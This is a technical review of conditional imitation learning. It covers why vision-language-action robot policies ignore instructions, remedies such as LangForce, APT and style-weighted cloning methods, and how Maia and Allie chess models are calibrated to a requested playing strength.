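The low rates for the new tasks could partly reflect a lack of skill, since the policies had little or no practice at them. The rates for the old tasks are better evidence that the policies ignored the instruction. In more than three-quarters of its trials, OpenVLA-OFT completed a task that nobody had asked for.

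Changing the instruction is a more reliable test than removing it, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input and a policy may fail for that reason alone. π0 completed only 18.5% of the ordinary tasks without an instruction, but when given a new instruction, it still carried out the old task in 45% of trials. Its low score without an instruction is therefore weak evidence that it depends heavily on language.

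Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in one of the four groups of tests, to check whether the policies lacked the skill for the new tasks or were defaulting to the old one. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore already do some of these tasks, but seeing the familiar object had kept them from doing so.

If a scene never occurred with a certain instruction in training, no term in the imitation loss depends on what the policy does with that pair. More varied demonstrations add the missing terms. With a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two alternative tasks. Adding the alternatives raised the uncertainty about the instruction at the start of an episode from zero to 0.37 and then 0.57 nats. On four of the alternative tasks,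 success rose from 3 of 40 trials to 8 and then 22. The extra demonstrations also taught the robot how to perform those tasks, so better use of the instruction may explain only part of the gain.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the reverse test, keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as up or down, and measured how often the arm ended up on the correct side of its starting point. Chance is 50%. With the original image, the arm moved in the stated direction in 98 of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with the image hidden and 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene. When the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, meaning the arm went against the instruction in about two-thirds of these cases.

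### Replaying a familiar movement

A policy can also respond to a new instruction without going to the object named. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested six policies on five LIBERO tasks in which the arm picks up a named grocery item. In each task's demonstrations, the target always stood in the same place. The researchers kept the scene but asked for a different item, which was not in its own training place, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

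| Policy | Place of the scene's usual target | Named item's place in training | The named item itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly did what the scene suggested. The π models usually changed their movement to suit the new instruction, but they went to where the named item had been in training, even though another item was now there. A test that only checked whether the instruction changes the movement would have counted this as control.

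The bound also explains this shortcut, with image and instruction swapped. For a policy that already has the instruction, seeing where the named item is can lower the loss by at most the uncertainty about its position given the instruction. If the butter was always in the same place when the instruction named it, that uncertainty is zero, and remembering the place works as well in training as looking for the butter.

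Zhang and colleagues also kept the instruction the same but switched the positions of the target and another item. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the target. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 trials and found the moved target in 42.

π0.5 did register where the item was. Zhang and colleagues looked at its attention, the weights that determine how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another. From the words for the named item, attention to that item's new position was 6.4 times the average for the image. In the four other policies they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

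The next experiment showed that π0.5 also used this information. An instruction can influence the action directly or by changing how the network processes the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. For this comparison, they excluded cases where the target's new position was also a familiar place for another item, which reduced the original count of successful reaches from 42 to 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced the count from 29 to zero, while blocking the direct route increased it from 29 to 64.

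In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests cannot show which one the policy uses. Blocking the direct route did not help π0, whose attention had not followed the moved items, so the same visible failure can have different causes. A remedy therefore has to work both when the instruction changes and when an object moves.

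### Rewarding information about the instruction

Some remedies work after training, including the forms of guidance that Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested. Others change the training itself. LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method, adds a reward for actions that reveal which instruction the policy received. For one recorded action, the reward is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,y)}{p(a\mid s)}=\log p(y\mid a,s)-\log p(y\mid s)$$

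The left-hand side compares the probability of the action with and without the instruction, and it is zero for a policy that ignores the instruction. The right-hand side, which follows from Bayes' rule, measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. With the true probabilities, the average of this quantity over the demonstrations equals $I(a;y\mid s)$. The reward can put more weight on the information already in the demonstrations, but it cannot add to it.

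Lian and colleagues estimate both sides with one network by adding 64 learned tokens that pass information to the action network. Each token can draw only on what comes before it in the input, so placing the tokens before the instruction gives a prediction from the image alone, and placing them after it gives one that also uses the instruction. They use the language model's probability for the words of the instruction for $p(y\mid\cdot)$.

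Unlike the formula, the implementation uses the tokens from the image-only arrangement in the reward, and these contain no information about the recorded action beyond what the image shows. In principle, they cannot make the instruction easier to guess than the image does. The derivation therefore does not explain the method's gains, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

Ordinary task success rose on all three simulated benchmarks, from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 96.5% to 98.4% on LIBERO. Adding the tokens without the new objective gave 57.5% on SimplerEnv, so most of the gain there came from the objective. The RoboCasa gain is weak evidence of better instruction following, because a policy without instructions already scores 44.7% on that benchmark.

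A test with a real robot arm and coloured blocks is more informative because the training scenes contained several colours and only the instruction identified the target. Success with a single target block rose from 21 to 25 of 30 trials for colours in the training data, and from 2 to 9 of 30 for a new colour.

### Learning the movements first

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, changed the order of training. The action network in a vision-language-action model usually starts from random values and has to learn the movements and the use of the instruction together. Xu and colleagues argue that it settles on the visual shortcut because images explain most of the actions, and that its early errors also damage the language abilities of the model it is attached to. Their method, action expert pretraining, has two stages:

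1. The action network learns to predict movements from images alone, using half of the pretraining data. The attached vision-language model stays fixed.
2. The researchers insert new layers that read the instruction, then train the action network on all the data. In the best-performing version, the vision-language model trains too.

By design, the first stage produces a policy that ignores its label. In the fork example, this policy would first learn the right spread of velocities. The remaining loss would be the 0.69 nats at the fork, which only the label can remove. If the scene completely determined the instruction, the instruction could not reduce the loss in the second stage either.

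The best evidence for the method comes from a simulated task in which the arm picks one of four objects, drawn at random from a larger set, and puts it in a container. The policy cannot tell from the scene which object the instruction will name. Adding the first stage raised the success rate from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with new ones. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, where there is little room for improvement, APT scored 96.1% and π0.5 scored 96.9%.

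The evidence from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes either the instruction or the object positions, is much less clear. Xu and colleagues ran APT and π0.5 on it, as did Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups got very different results. The figures below are average success rates over the three suites that both papers cover.

| Policy | Source of the figures | New instruction, same scene | Same instruction, moved objects |
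|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Xu and colleagues | 0.7% | 25.0% |
| LangForce | Xu and colleagues | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| APT | Xu and colleagues | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| π0.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| APT | Zhang and colleagues | 30.9% | 18.8% |

The papers nearly agree about APT's success with new instructions but disagree about π0.5, the policy it is meant to improve on. By Xu and colleagues' figures, APT is 32 points better than π0.5 with new instructions and 7 points better with moved objects. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, it is 1 point better with new instructions and 13 points worse with moved objects. In Zhang and colleagues' test with new instructions, APT still went to the named object first in 50.1% of trials, compared with 44.6% for π0.5. Until someone explains the difference in the π0.5 scores, the pick-and-place experiment, which compares the same model with and without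 the first stage, is more reliable evidence of what the method does.

In Xu and colleagues' test, LangForce showed the opposite pattern to π0.5, with more success on new instructions and less with moved objects. Xu and colleagues suggest that tying actions closely to words suppresses the visual cues a policy needs to find a moved object. That would fit the shortcut Zhang and colleagues found in the π models. But LangForce and π0.5 also differ in their underlying models and training data, and Xu and colleagues did not test LangForce's model without its extra objective.

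### Training without images

Lin and colleagues removed the shortcut by hiding the images during an early stage of training, when the policy predicts a movement from its description and the robot's joint positions. To get the descriptions, they cut 9,560 robot recordings into short movements, used a vision-language model to describe each one, and had people check the results. This left 33,116 segments with descriptions such as moving up or turning the wrist. The policy later trains on complete tasks with images.

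Hiding the image changes the bound, because the joint positions alone usually don't determine the next movement. $H(y\mid s)$ is then large, and the description can lower the loss considerably. A fair comparison uses the same segments with their images restored.

| Early training on short movements | LIBERO | MetaWorld | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| With images | 94.4% | 79.8% | 48.3% |
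| Without images | 95.3% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 95.8% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Training without images beat training with them in every column. The gain is small on LIBERO and about three points on MetaWorld, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. It is 33 points on the real robot, where the tasks depend most on the instruction. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three positions on a shelf, or place a drink in one of nine cells, and the starting scene was the same for every target. If all targets were equally common, a policy that moved perfectly but ignored the instruction would average about 23%.

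Each real-robot success rate comes from 60 trials, so a difference of 33 points is convincing. However, the rates do not distinguish failures caused by choosing the wrong target from those caused by clumsy movement, so part of the gain may come from better motor skill.

Lin and colleagues repeated their direction test after the early stage. The arm moved the right way in 99% of cases, and in 95% when the joint positions came from a recording of the opposite movement. But the images were still hidden, and the policy had not yet trained on complete tasks. They have not yet run the finished policy through the test in which a conflicting image had reversed most movements.

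## Would a perfect imitator obey every request?

Yes, if four conditions hold:

1. The label is an exact function of the path.
2. In any given state, each action has only one possible outcome.
3. The policy remembers everything that has happened so far in the rollout.
4. The user requests only labels that occur in the demonstrations from the same starting state.

Under these conditions, a policy that reproduces the demonstrations perfectly matches the requested label every time, so imitation and control do not conflict as goals. When a trained policy appears to imitate well but does not match the requested label, either one of the conditions does not hold or the imitation is less accurate than it appears.

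### Why both losses have the same minimum

Let $p$ be the distribution of the demonstrations and $h_t=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$ the history up to step $t$. The imitation loss is lowest when the policy gives each action the probability it has among demonstrations with the same history and label, so $\pi^\star(a\mid h_t,y)=p(a\mid h_t,y)$. Start this policy in $s_1$ and request $y$. The actions determine all the later states, so the probability of a rollout is the product of its action probabilities:

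$$P^{\pi^\star}(\tau\mid s_1,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid h_t,y)=p(\tau\mid s_1,y)$$

The second equality is the chain rule of probability. The rollouts therefore have the same distribution as the demonstrations that began in $s_1$ and satisfy $\lambda(\tau)=y$. Every rollout then has label $y$, so style-consistency is 100%, and the style-consistency loss that Zhan and colleagues added to training is zero. The same policy minimises both losses, whatever their weights.

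If chance affects the outcomes, the label also carries information about luck, which no policy can reproduce.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a related result for labels that request a total reward. Suppose that at least a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations from each starting state reach the requested total, that an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and that an action has an unusual outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$. The average total then falls short of the request by at most

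$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With $\epsilon=0$ there is no shortfall, however rare the request is in the data. For this kind of label, the policy only has to subtract each reward it receives from the requested total, as Decision Transformer does, so it doesn't need its full history.

### How close to perfect is close enough?

No trained policy is a perfect imitator. Let $\delta$ be the amount, in nats per path, by which a policy's imitation loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the conditions above hold and the tester requests labels as often as they occur in the demonstrations, then

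$$\text{style-consistency}\ \ge\ e^{-\delta}$$

$\delta$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations with the requested label and the policy's rollouts. Sorting all paths into those that have the label and those that don't cannot increase this divergence. All of the demonstrations are in the first group, along with a share $c$ of the rollouts, so the divergence after sorting is $-\ln c$. This cannot exceed $\delta$, which gives the bound.

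In the earlier example of a path with one fork, the policy that ignored the label had an excess loss of 0.69 nats. At that excess, the bound guarantees 50% control, which is what the policy achieved. To guarantee 90% control, the excess must be at most 0.105 nats per path, or 0.0044 per step over 24 steps. Zhan and colleagues' two basketball policies differed by 0.11 per step. An excess of that size over 24 steps guarantees only 7% control, although the actual control can be much better. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real demonstrations, so nobody can calculate $\delta$ from the imitation loss alone.

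The guarantee is weaker for rare labels because almost all of the excess could come from a single one. If a label accounts for a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations from each starting state, control over that label is at least $e^{-\delta/\alpha}$. An excess of $\delta = 0.01$ nats guarantees 99% control on average, but only 37% for a label that appears on 1% of demonstrations.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for total rewards also contains the factor $1/\alpha$. If $L$ is the excess loss per step, imperfect training costs at most

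$$\frac{C}{\alpha}H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

in total reward, where $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the demonstrators did. This is useful for seeing what matters, but not for predicting performance. With 24 steps, $C=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and an excess of only 0.001 nats per step, the bound is about 52, more than twice the highest total that 24 steps can bring.

### A policy without memory

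Suppose a runner on a treadmill takes two steps, each either fast or slow, and the requested label is "exactly one fast step". Half of the demonstrations with this label are fast then slow, and the other half are slow then fast. The state looks the same before both steps.

A policy with memory chooses the first step at random and then takes the opposite one. It always obeys the request, and its imitation loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

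A memoryless policy has the same input at both steps, and half of the recorded actions for that input are fast, so its loss is lowest, at 1.39 nats, when it chooses "fast" with probability 1/2 at each step. Its four possible rollouts are then equally likely, and two have exactly one fast step, so it obeys half the time. No other memoryless policy does better, because one that chooses "fast" with probability $q$ obeys with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/2.

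If the policy is given the step number, but still not its earlier actions, it can favour one order by going fast with probability $q$ on the first step and slow with probability $q$ on the second. It then obeys with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, and its loss is $-\ln q-\ln(1-q)$.

| $q$ | Requests obeyed | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 2.41 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |

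At $q=1$ the policy always obeys, but it assigns zero probability to half of the demonstrations. This type of policy has to trade imitation for control because it has no memory, whereas a policy that remembers its first step can have both.

Real labels can create the same problem. The basketball displacement label depends on where the player started, and a policy that receives only the current position lacks that information.

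### Requests outside the data

A perfect imitator never reaches a situation for which it has no guidance. It only chooses actions that occur in demonstrations with the requested label, so at least one such demonstration always continues from where it is. An imperfect imitator can make a mistake that takes it outside those demonstrations. Petitbois et al. (2026) give the example of a running policy that trips and falls. If every recorded time step on the ground is labeled "slow", no demonstration shows what to do there when the request is "fast". A policy that makes such a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average, and can't recover, has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

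Some requests are outside the data from the start. In one of Petitbois and colleagues' simulations, an agent moves within a square, and the demonstrations show it drawing circles wherever it starts. The circles vary in size, speed and direction. *Style alignment* measures control as the share of steps that have the requested label. The policy is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, with the label as an extra input.

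| Requested property | Chance | Style alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of turn | 50% | 100.0% |
| Speed | 33.3% | 99.9% |
| Radius of the circle | 33.3% | 99.1% |
| Area of the square | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Direction of movement | 12.5% | 4.4% |

The first three properties don't depend on the starting point, so the demonstrations cover nearly every request and plain cloning obeys almost perfectly, as the common-optimum argument predicts. But an agent that starts in one area and is asked for another has no demonstration to follow, because the demonstrators stayed where they started. The last request is also partly impossible, because even at its lowest speed, an agent moving in one direction would cross the whole square in 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

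In a second data set, the demonstrators first travelled to another place and then drew their circle. The policy could now have learnt to travel, but alignment with the requested area rose only to 16.7%, because each step's label gives the agent's current area, not its destination. While an agent crosses the top left on its way to the bottom right, its steps have the label "top left".

Labelling each step separately also makes the coverage condition harder to meet. For example, a simulated humanoid starts each episode lying down, and those steps are labelled "immobile" even if it runs later. Conditional cloning matched the requested speed in 32.6% of its steps, compared with 33.3% by chance.

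One remedy is to collect the missing demonstrations. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes interactive imitation, in which an expert supplies the right actions for states that the trained policy reaches. The expert must be able to demonstrate each requested style from each awkward state.

Sometimes the data contain every necessary step but not the complete path. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in an environment without randomness. One route offers 1 point per step, but demonstrators on it take the rewarded action only one time in ten. The other offers half a point per step, and demonstrators on it take the rewarded action half the time. To get a policy that favors the better route, the user must request a total above half the number of steps. With 20 steps, at most one demonstration in ten billion reaches such a total. A method that learns the value of individual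 steps could combine them into the better path, a process reinforcement learning researchers call *stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that cloning with a requested reward cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

### Weighting the steps that reveal the label

Behaviour cloning gives every recorded step the same weight, although a label may depend on only a few of them. A driver who overtakes on the left and one who overtakes on the right drive alike until they overtake. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, multiply each step's loss by

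$$w(s,a,y)=\frac{p(y\mid s,a)}{p(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio, so the method is called BCPMI. With four equally common styles, a step shared by all four has weight 1, and a step found in only one has weight 4. A second network estimates the ratio by learning to tell real combinations of state, action and label from combinations with a randomly drawn label.

The weights change which policy minimises the loss. By Bayes' rule, the new optimum is

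$$\pi(a\mid s,y)\ \propto\ \frac{p(a\mid s,y)^2}{p(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose demonstrators with the requested label go left 60% of the time, and demonstrators overall go left 50% of the time. A perfect imitator also goes left 60% of the time, but a policy that is optimal under BCPMI goes left 69% of the time. BCPMI therefore exaggerates what is distinctive about a style instead of imitating it perfectly. The two optima agree only in special cases. Yang and colleagues prove that BCPMI reduces to ordinary cloning when the label is unrelated to the steps, and to cloning each style separately when every step reveals its label.

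The version they train also subtracts the average weight from every weight to make training more stable. Steps whose weights were below average then have negative weights, which push the policy away from the recorded action.

On the basketball data, cloning each style separately gave an average style-consistency of 79.7% for destination and 68.4% for curvature. BCPMI raised these to 91.9% and 80.6%, while Zhan and colleagues' style-consistency loss reached 97% and 81%. The comparison with Zhan and colleagues' results is rough because the classes may differ, but BCPMI needs neither rollouts nor a dynamics model during training. Its advantage over cloning was less consistent in Petitbois and colleagues' experiments. It scored about seven points higher than conditional cloning on one set of Cheetah recordings, less than one point higher on another, and ten points lower on the simpler of two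 humanoid tasks.

Yang and colleagues measured closeness to the demonstrations in one experiment, where an agent moves in a straight line for 75 steps and then draws one of four circles. They used two distance measures to compare paths and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare distributions of states and actions. BCPMI was closer to the requested style than separate cloning in 11 of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The clearest gain was for the third circle, where the divergence fell from 0.271 to 0.135. Weighting improved fidelity here, which is consistent with the formula because most steps on a circle reveal which style they belong to, and this makes the BCPMI optimum close to ordinary imitation.

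Yang and colleagues report only control for basketball and Atari games, explaining that the other measures are hard to compute without access to the demonstrators' policies. But the negative log-density of held-out demonstrations doesn't require that access, and Zhan and colleagues had already reported a similar score for the same basketball data.

### Sharing actions between similar demonstrations

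In 2025, Petitbois and colleagues tested a method that needs no labels during training. The method learns a vector $z_i$ for each demonstration $\tau_i$, and the policy clones the demonstration's actions given that vector. To request a property, such as a path of 70 to 80 steps, the user picks the vector of a demonstration that has it. The vector also partly substitutes for memory, because it specifies a plan for the whole path.

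This method, ZBC, has severe coverage problems, since each vector occurs only with the states along one path. A small deviation produces a combination that training never included. The weighted version, WZBC, also trains the policy to take actions from one demonstration when it receives the vector of another, with weight

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,\nu(\tau_i,\tau_j)\big)$$

Here $\nu$ is the distance between the two paths, scaled so that the most distant path is at 1. With $\beta=10$, the value used in the experiments, a path at distance 0.1 has weight 0.37 and one at distance 0.5 has weight 0.007. The policy can thus learn from neighbouring demonstrations what to do when it drifts.

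Petitbois and colleagues tested this in a maze with 100 demonstrations of 12 routes. They again measured fidelity by the difference in route frequencies, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

| Maze | Distance, ZBC | Distance, WZBC | Success, ZBC | Success, WZBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 0.256 | 0.248 | 100% | 99% |
| Start moved slightly | 1.152 | 0.828 | 44.8% | 68.4% |
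| Start anywhere | 1.556 | 1.552 | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| Random disturbances | 0.729 | 0.744 | 63.2% | 74.4% |

Both methods imitated well from the original start but got much worse when the start or the movements changed. Sharing actions improved success in all three altered mazes but brought the routes noticeably closer to the demonstrations in only one, where the start moved slightly. The distance between the agent's routes and the demonstrations is harder to interpret when the agent can start anywhere, since the recorded routes may no longer be sensible from its starting point.

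Sharing can also reduce fidelity. When a robot arm had to push a box into position from the inside or the outside, WZBC succeeded in 80.6% of rollouts and ZBC in 55.2%, but the distance from the demonstrations was 0.552 for WZBC and 0.172 for ZBC. The gain in success is uncertain because Petitbois and colleagues report a spread across seeds of 3 points for ZBC in the paper but 43 points for the same experiment on the project page.

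The test of control was much smaller. Petitbois and colleagues requested paths of 70 to 80 steps in the maze and compared the rollouts with the demonstrations of that length. They plotted the results and concluded that the policy reproduced the requested part of the data, but they did not report how many rollouts had the requested length. This evidence is too limited to show how control relates to reconstruction, which the paper also measures.

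### Learning which actions lead to the label

SCIQL, the method in Petitbois and colleagues' 2026 paper, treats the requested label as a goal to reach. It uses only recorded data, in three steps:

1. Relabelling pairs each recorded step with a label drawn at random from the whole data set. A step in which the humanoid gets up, originally "slow", can now also appear with the request "fast".
2. Value learning estimates how much of the requested style will follow. A step earns 1 if its original label matches the request and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is this reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $Q(s,a,y)=\mathbb{1}\{y_t=y\}+\gamma V(s',y)$.
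3. The policy clones recorded actions with weight $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, so it mostly copies actions that lead to the requested style sooner or for longer than the alternatives.

For example, one recording may go from slow to medium speed and another from medium to fast. Value learning gives medium speed a high value when the request is "fast", because the second recording shows that fast running can follow. The acceleration in the first recording then gets a large weight, although that runner never became fast. With the discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ from the experiments, being 50 steps away from running fast permanently has a value of 60.5, and being 60 steps away has a value of 54.7.

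Petitbois and colleagues also tested relabelling without value learning, where each step takes a label from later in the same recording and the policy clones the action. The table gives style alignment averaged over all labels and five seeds. Each recording in the "fixed" Cheetah data keeps one behaviour, while the behaviour changes during a recording in the "varying" data (halfcheetah-vary).

| Data | No label | Conditional cloning | BCPMI | Relabelling only | SCIQL |
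|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 29.1% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 74.6% |
| Cheetah, fixed | 30.0% | 51.2% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Cheetah, varying | 30.0% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| Humanoid, starts lying down | 33.3% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% | 83.5% |

Alignment improved most when the requests were outside the data. For the requested area of the square, it rose from 15.0% with conditional cloning to 65.9% with relabelling and 98.0% with SCIQL. For the speed of the humanoid that starts lying down, SCIQL raised alignment from 32.6% to 83.7%.

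Relabelling alone fails on the varying data because a recording may go from slow to fast and back to slow. The fast steps can then get the label "slow", which teaches the policy to run fast when the user asks for slow. SCIQL gives these steps little weight because they delay the requested style.

SCIQL's 78.9% on the varying Cheetah data averages very different results. Alignment was between 96.7% and 99.2% for speed, body angle and torso height, but about 50% for the height of each foot. A running robot's feet go up and down, so it probably can't keep a foot in any one of four height classes all the time.

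When the data covered the requests, SCIQL did worse than conditional cloning. On the circles' direction of turn, SCIQL scored 82.6% and conditional cloning scored 100%. Petitbois and colleagues restored the top score by training on the recorded labels instead of random ones, so the best choice depends on whether the demonstrations cover the request.

### When some labels are wrong

Petitbois and colleagues also replaced a share of the Cheetah labels for speed and body angle with random wrong ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, all the cloning methods fell to the level of a policy with no label. SCIQL still did better with 60% wrong labels than the other methods did with no wrong labels.

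The cloning methods lost more control than expected from the amount of noise, probably because the state already shows how fast the robot is moving. With correct labels, a slow robot is almost never labelled "fast", so the loss barely constrains what the policy does with that combination, and the network may generalise usefully. Wrong labels add examples in which a slow robot is labelled "fast" and keeps running slowly, so a perfect imitator of these data would ignore the label.

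SCIQL is more robust because it compares how often each label occurs with similar steps. With three labels, the correct one remains the most common until two-thirds of the labels are wrong. Beyond that point, SCIQL's alignment fell towards zero, as this explanation predicts.

### Style against reward

SCIQL can also optimise a task reward, such as running forward quickly without wasting effort. Its main baseline in this test was an adapted version of SORL, the method from *Stylized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The original SORL finds styles without labels. It alternates between estimating which of several policies best explains each recording and training each policy on the recordings assigned to it. It then improves each policy's reward while limiting how far its actions can move from the style it learned. Petitbois and colleagues adapted SORL by replacing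 the discovered styles with labels.

SCIQL combines the advantage for style, $A^{\text{style}}$, with the advantage for reward, $A^{\text{reward}}$, where an advantage is how much better an action is than the usual one:

$$A^{\text{style}}+\sigma(A^{\text{style}})\,A^{\text{reward}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ works as a gate. It is close to 1 for actions that help the style, 0.5 for neutral ones and close to 0 for harmful ones, so a high reward has little influence when the action would spoil the style. Reversing the roles gives priority to reward. These are the results for the varying Cheetah data:

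| Policy | Style alignment | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| SORL, no weight on reward | 46.7% | 35.9 |
| SORL, moderate weight | 37.0% | 79.0 |
| SORL, high weight | 31.1% | 82.6 |
| SCIQL, style only | 78.9% | 50.6 |
| SCIQL, style first | 77.8% | 58.0 |
| SCIQL, reward first | 41.8% | 84.6 |

A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Here the front consists of the three SCIQL policies. The *hypervolume* of a front is the area of all combinations of scores that at least one of its policies equals or beats. Measured from zero on both axes, it is about 5,680 for SCIQL, 68% larger than the 3,380 or so for SORL. Across all the data sets, Petitbois and colleagues report gains of 41% to 163%. The gate still doesn't always protect style. When they cut the Cheetah recordings into short segments, adding the reward raised the task score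 from 47.0 to 70.0 but lowered style alignment from 78.0% to 60.8%.

These fronts show a trade-off between style and reward, not between style and fidelity. Style and reward can conflict because a robot that has to run slowly cannot earn the full reward for speed. Under the four conditions, a single policy can maximize both fidelity and control, so a trade-off between them could arise only if a condition fails or training is imperfect. Petitbois and colleagues did not measure how closely SCIQL's rollouts resemble the demonstrations, so their results don't establish whether such a trade-off exists.

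| Method | Measure of fidelity | Measure of control |
|---|---|---|
| BCPMI | Distance from demonstrated paths, in one simulation | Share of rollouts with the requested label |
| SORL, original version | Whether the learned styles occur in the data | None, since the user cannot specify a style |
| WZBC | Difference in how often each behaviour occurs | Plots for one requested path length |
| SCIQL | None | Share of steps with the requested label |

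SCIQL copies only recorded actions, which limits how strange its behaviour can become, but it favours actions that reach the requested style soonest. A humanoid might therefore get up faster than the demonstrators usually did. Researchers could check this for requests that the data cover by comparing the policy's rollouts with demonstrations that have the same label and starting state. Other requests have no such demonstrations, so researchers would first have to decide what a faithful response should look like.

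## Does predicting human chess moves better make a model's playing strength easier to set?

Predicting human moves better makes playing strength only slightly easier to set, judging by the one large trial that measured both. Allie, a chess model from 2024, predicted four percentage points more human moves than the older Maia networks, but its playing strength still missed the requested level by 127 rating points on average, compared with 146 for Maia. Adding a small amount of search to Allie cut the error to 49 points and hardly changed how many moves it predicted. Prediction accuracy counts how often the model's first choice matches a person's, so a rare mistake barely affects it, even if that mistake decides the game.

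### Ratings, accuracy and calibration error

Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected result. If a win counts 1 and a draw one half, a player rated $d$ points above the opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A player's expected score is 50% against an equal opponent, 76% with a lead of 200 rating points and 99% with a lead of 800. The models in this section learned from games on Lichess, a free chess site that uses a descendant of the Elo system. In 2020 the average rating there was 1525, and 10% of players were above 2000.

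The fidelity score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. Testers usually leave out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. No model can reach 100%, because a player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, the paper that introduced Allie, adds a measure of control called *skill calibration error*. The model plays against people, and the label is the opponent's own rating. A model that scores 50% against a group of opponents is as strong as they are, and one that scores 75% is performing 193 points above them. For each group $B$ of games, the error is

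$$\text{SCE}(B)=\left|\,\text{SystemElo}(B)-\text{HumanElo}(B)\,\right|$$

where the first term is the model's estimated performance and the second is its opponents' average rating. The groups are 200 points wide and run from 1000 to 2600. A model that ignored its label and always played at 1800 would have a mean error of about 400 points.

### One network for each rating band

Before Maia, developers usually weakened a chess engine by limiting how far ahead it looks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The limit changed Stockfish's strength, but the limited versions matched only 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. An engine's strength can therefore be adjustable even when it predicts human moves poorly.

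Maia's nine networks each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. Each network predicted best at or near its own band, but the differences were small. The network for 1900 still matched 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players, while the best result of any network on any band was 52.9%. A label that is wrong by 800 rating points, a gap large enough to decide nearly every game, therefore lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points. The networks for 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions.

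The networks' playing strength did not follow their labels closely either. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in their Lichess announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that each network plays above the rating band it learned from. They compared the 1100 network to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. If 40% of such players find the right move in some position and 15% make each of four different mistakes, the right move is the most common one. A network that always plays the move it predicts is most likely would then play the right move every time, although most of the players it imitates would not.

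*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* (jk_182, 2024), a Lichess blog post, reports results for three of the Maia networks on 20,552 chess puzzles. Judged by their first moves, the networks for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. Puzzles test only one part of chess, but the networks labelled 1100 and 1900 that play on Lichess also had ratings within 200 points of each other.

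### One network with a rating input

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with one. Vectors for the 11 rating categories change how strongly this network weighs different features of the position. Its average accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network.

Tang and colleagues also wanted the predictions to be coherent as the rating rises. With nine independent networks, a mistake could disappear at one level and return at the next. They checked two properties on 100,000 positions:

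- The probability of the best move rises at every step up in rating. This held in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for Maia.
- The predicted move switches once, from a worse move to the best one, and never switches back. This held in about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for Maia.

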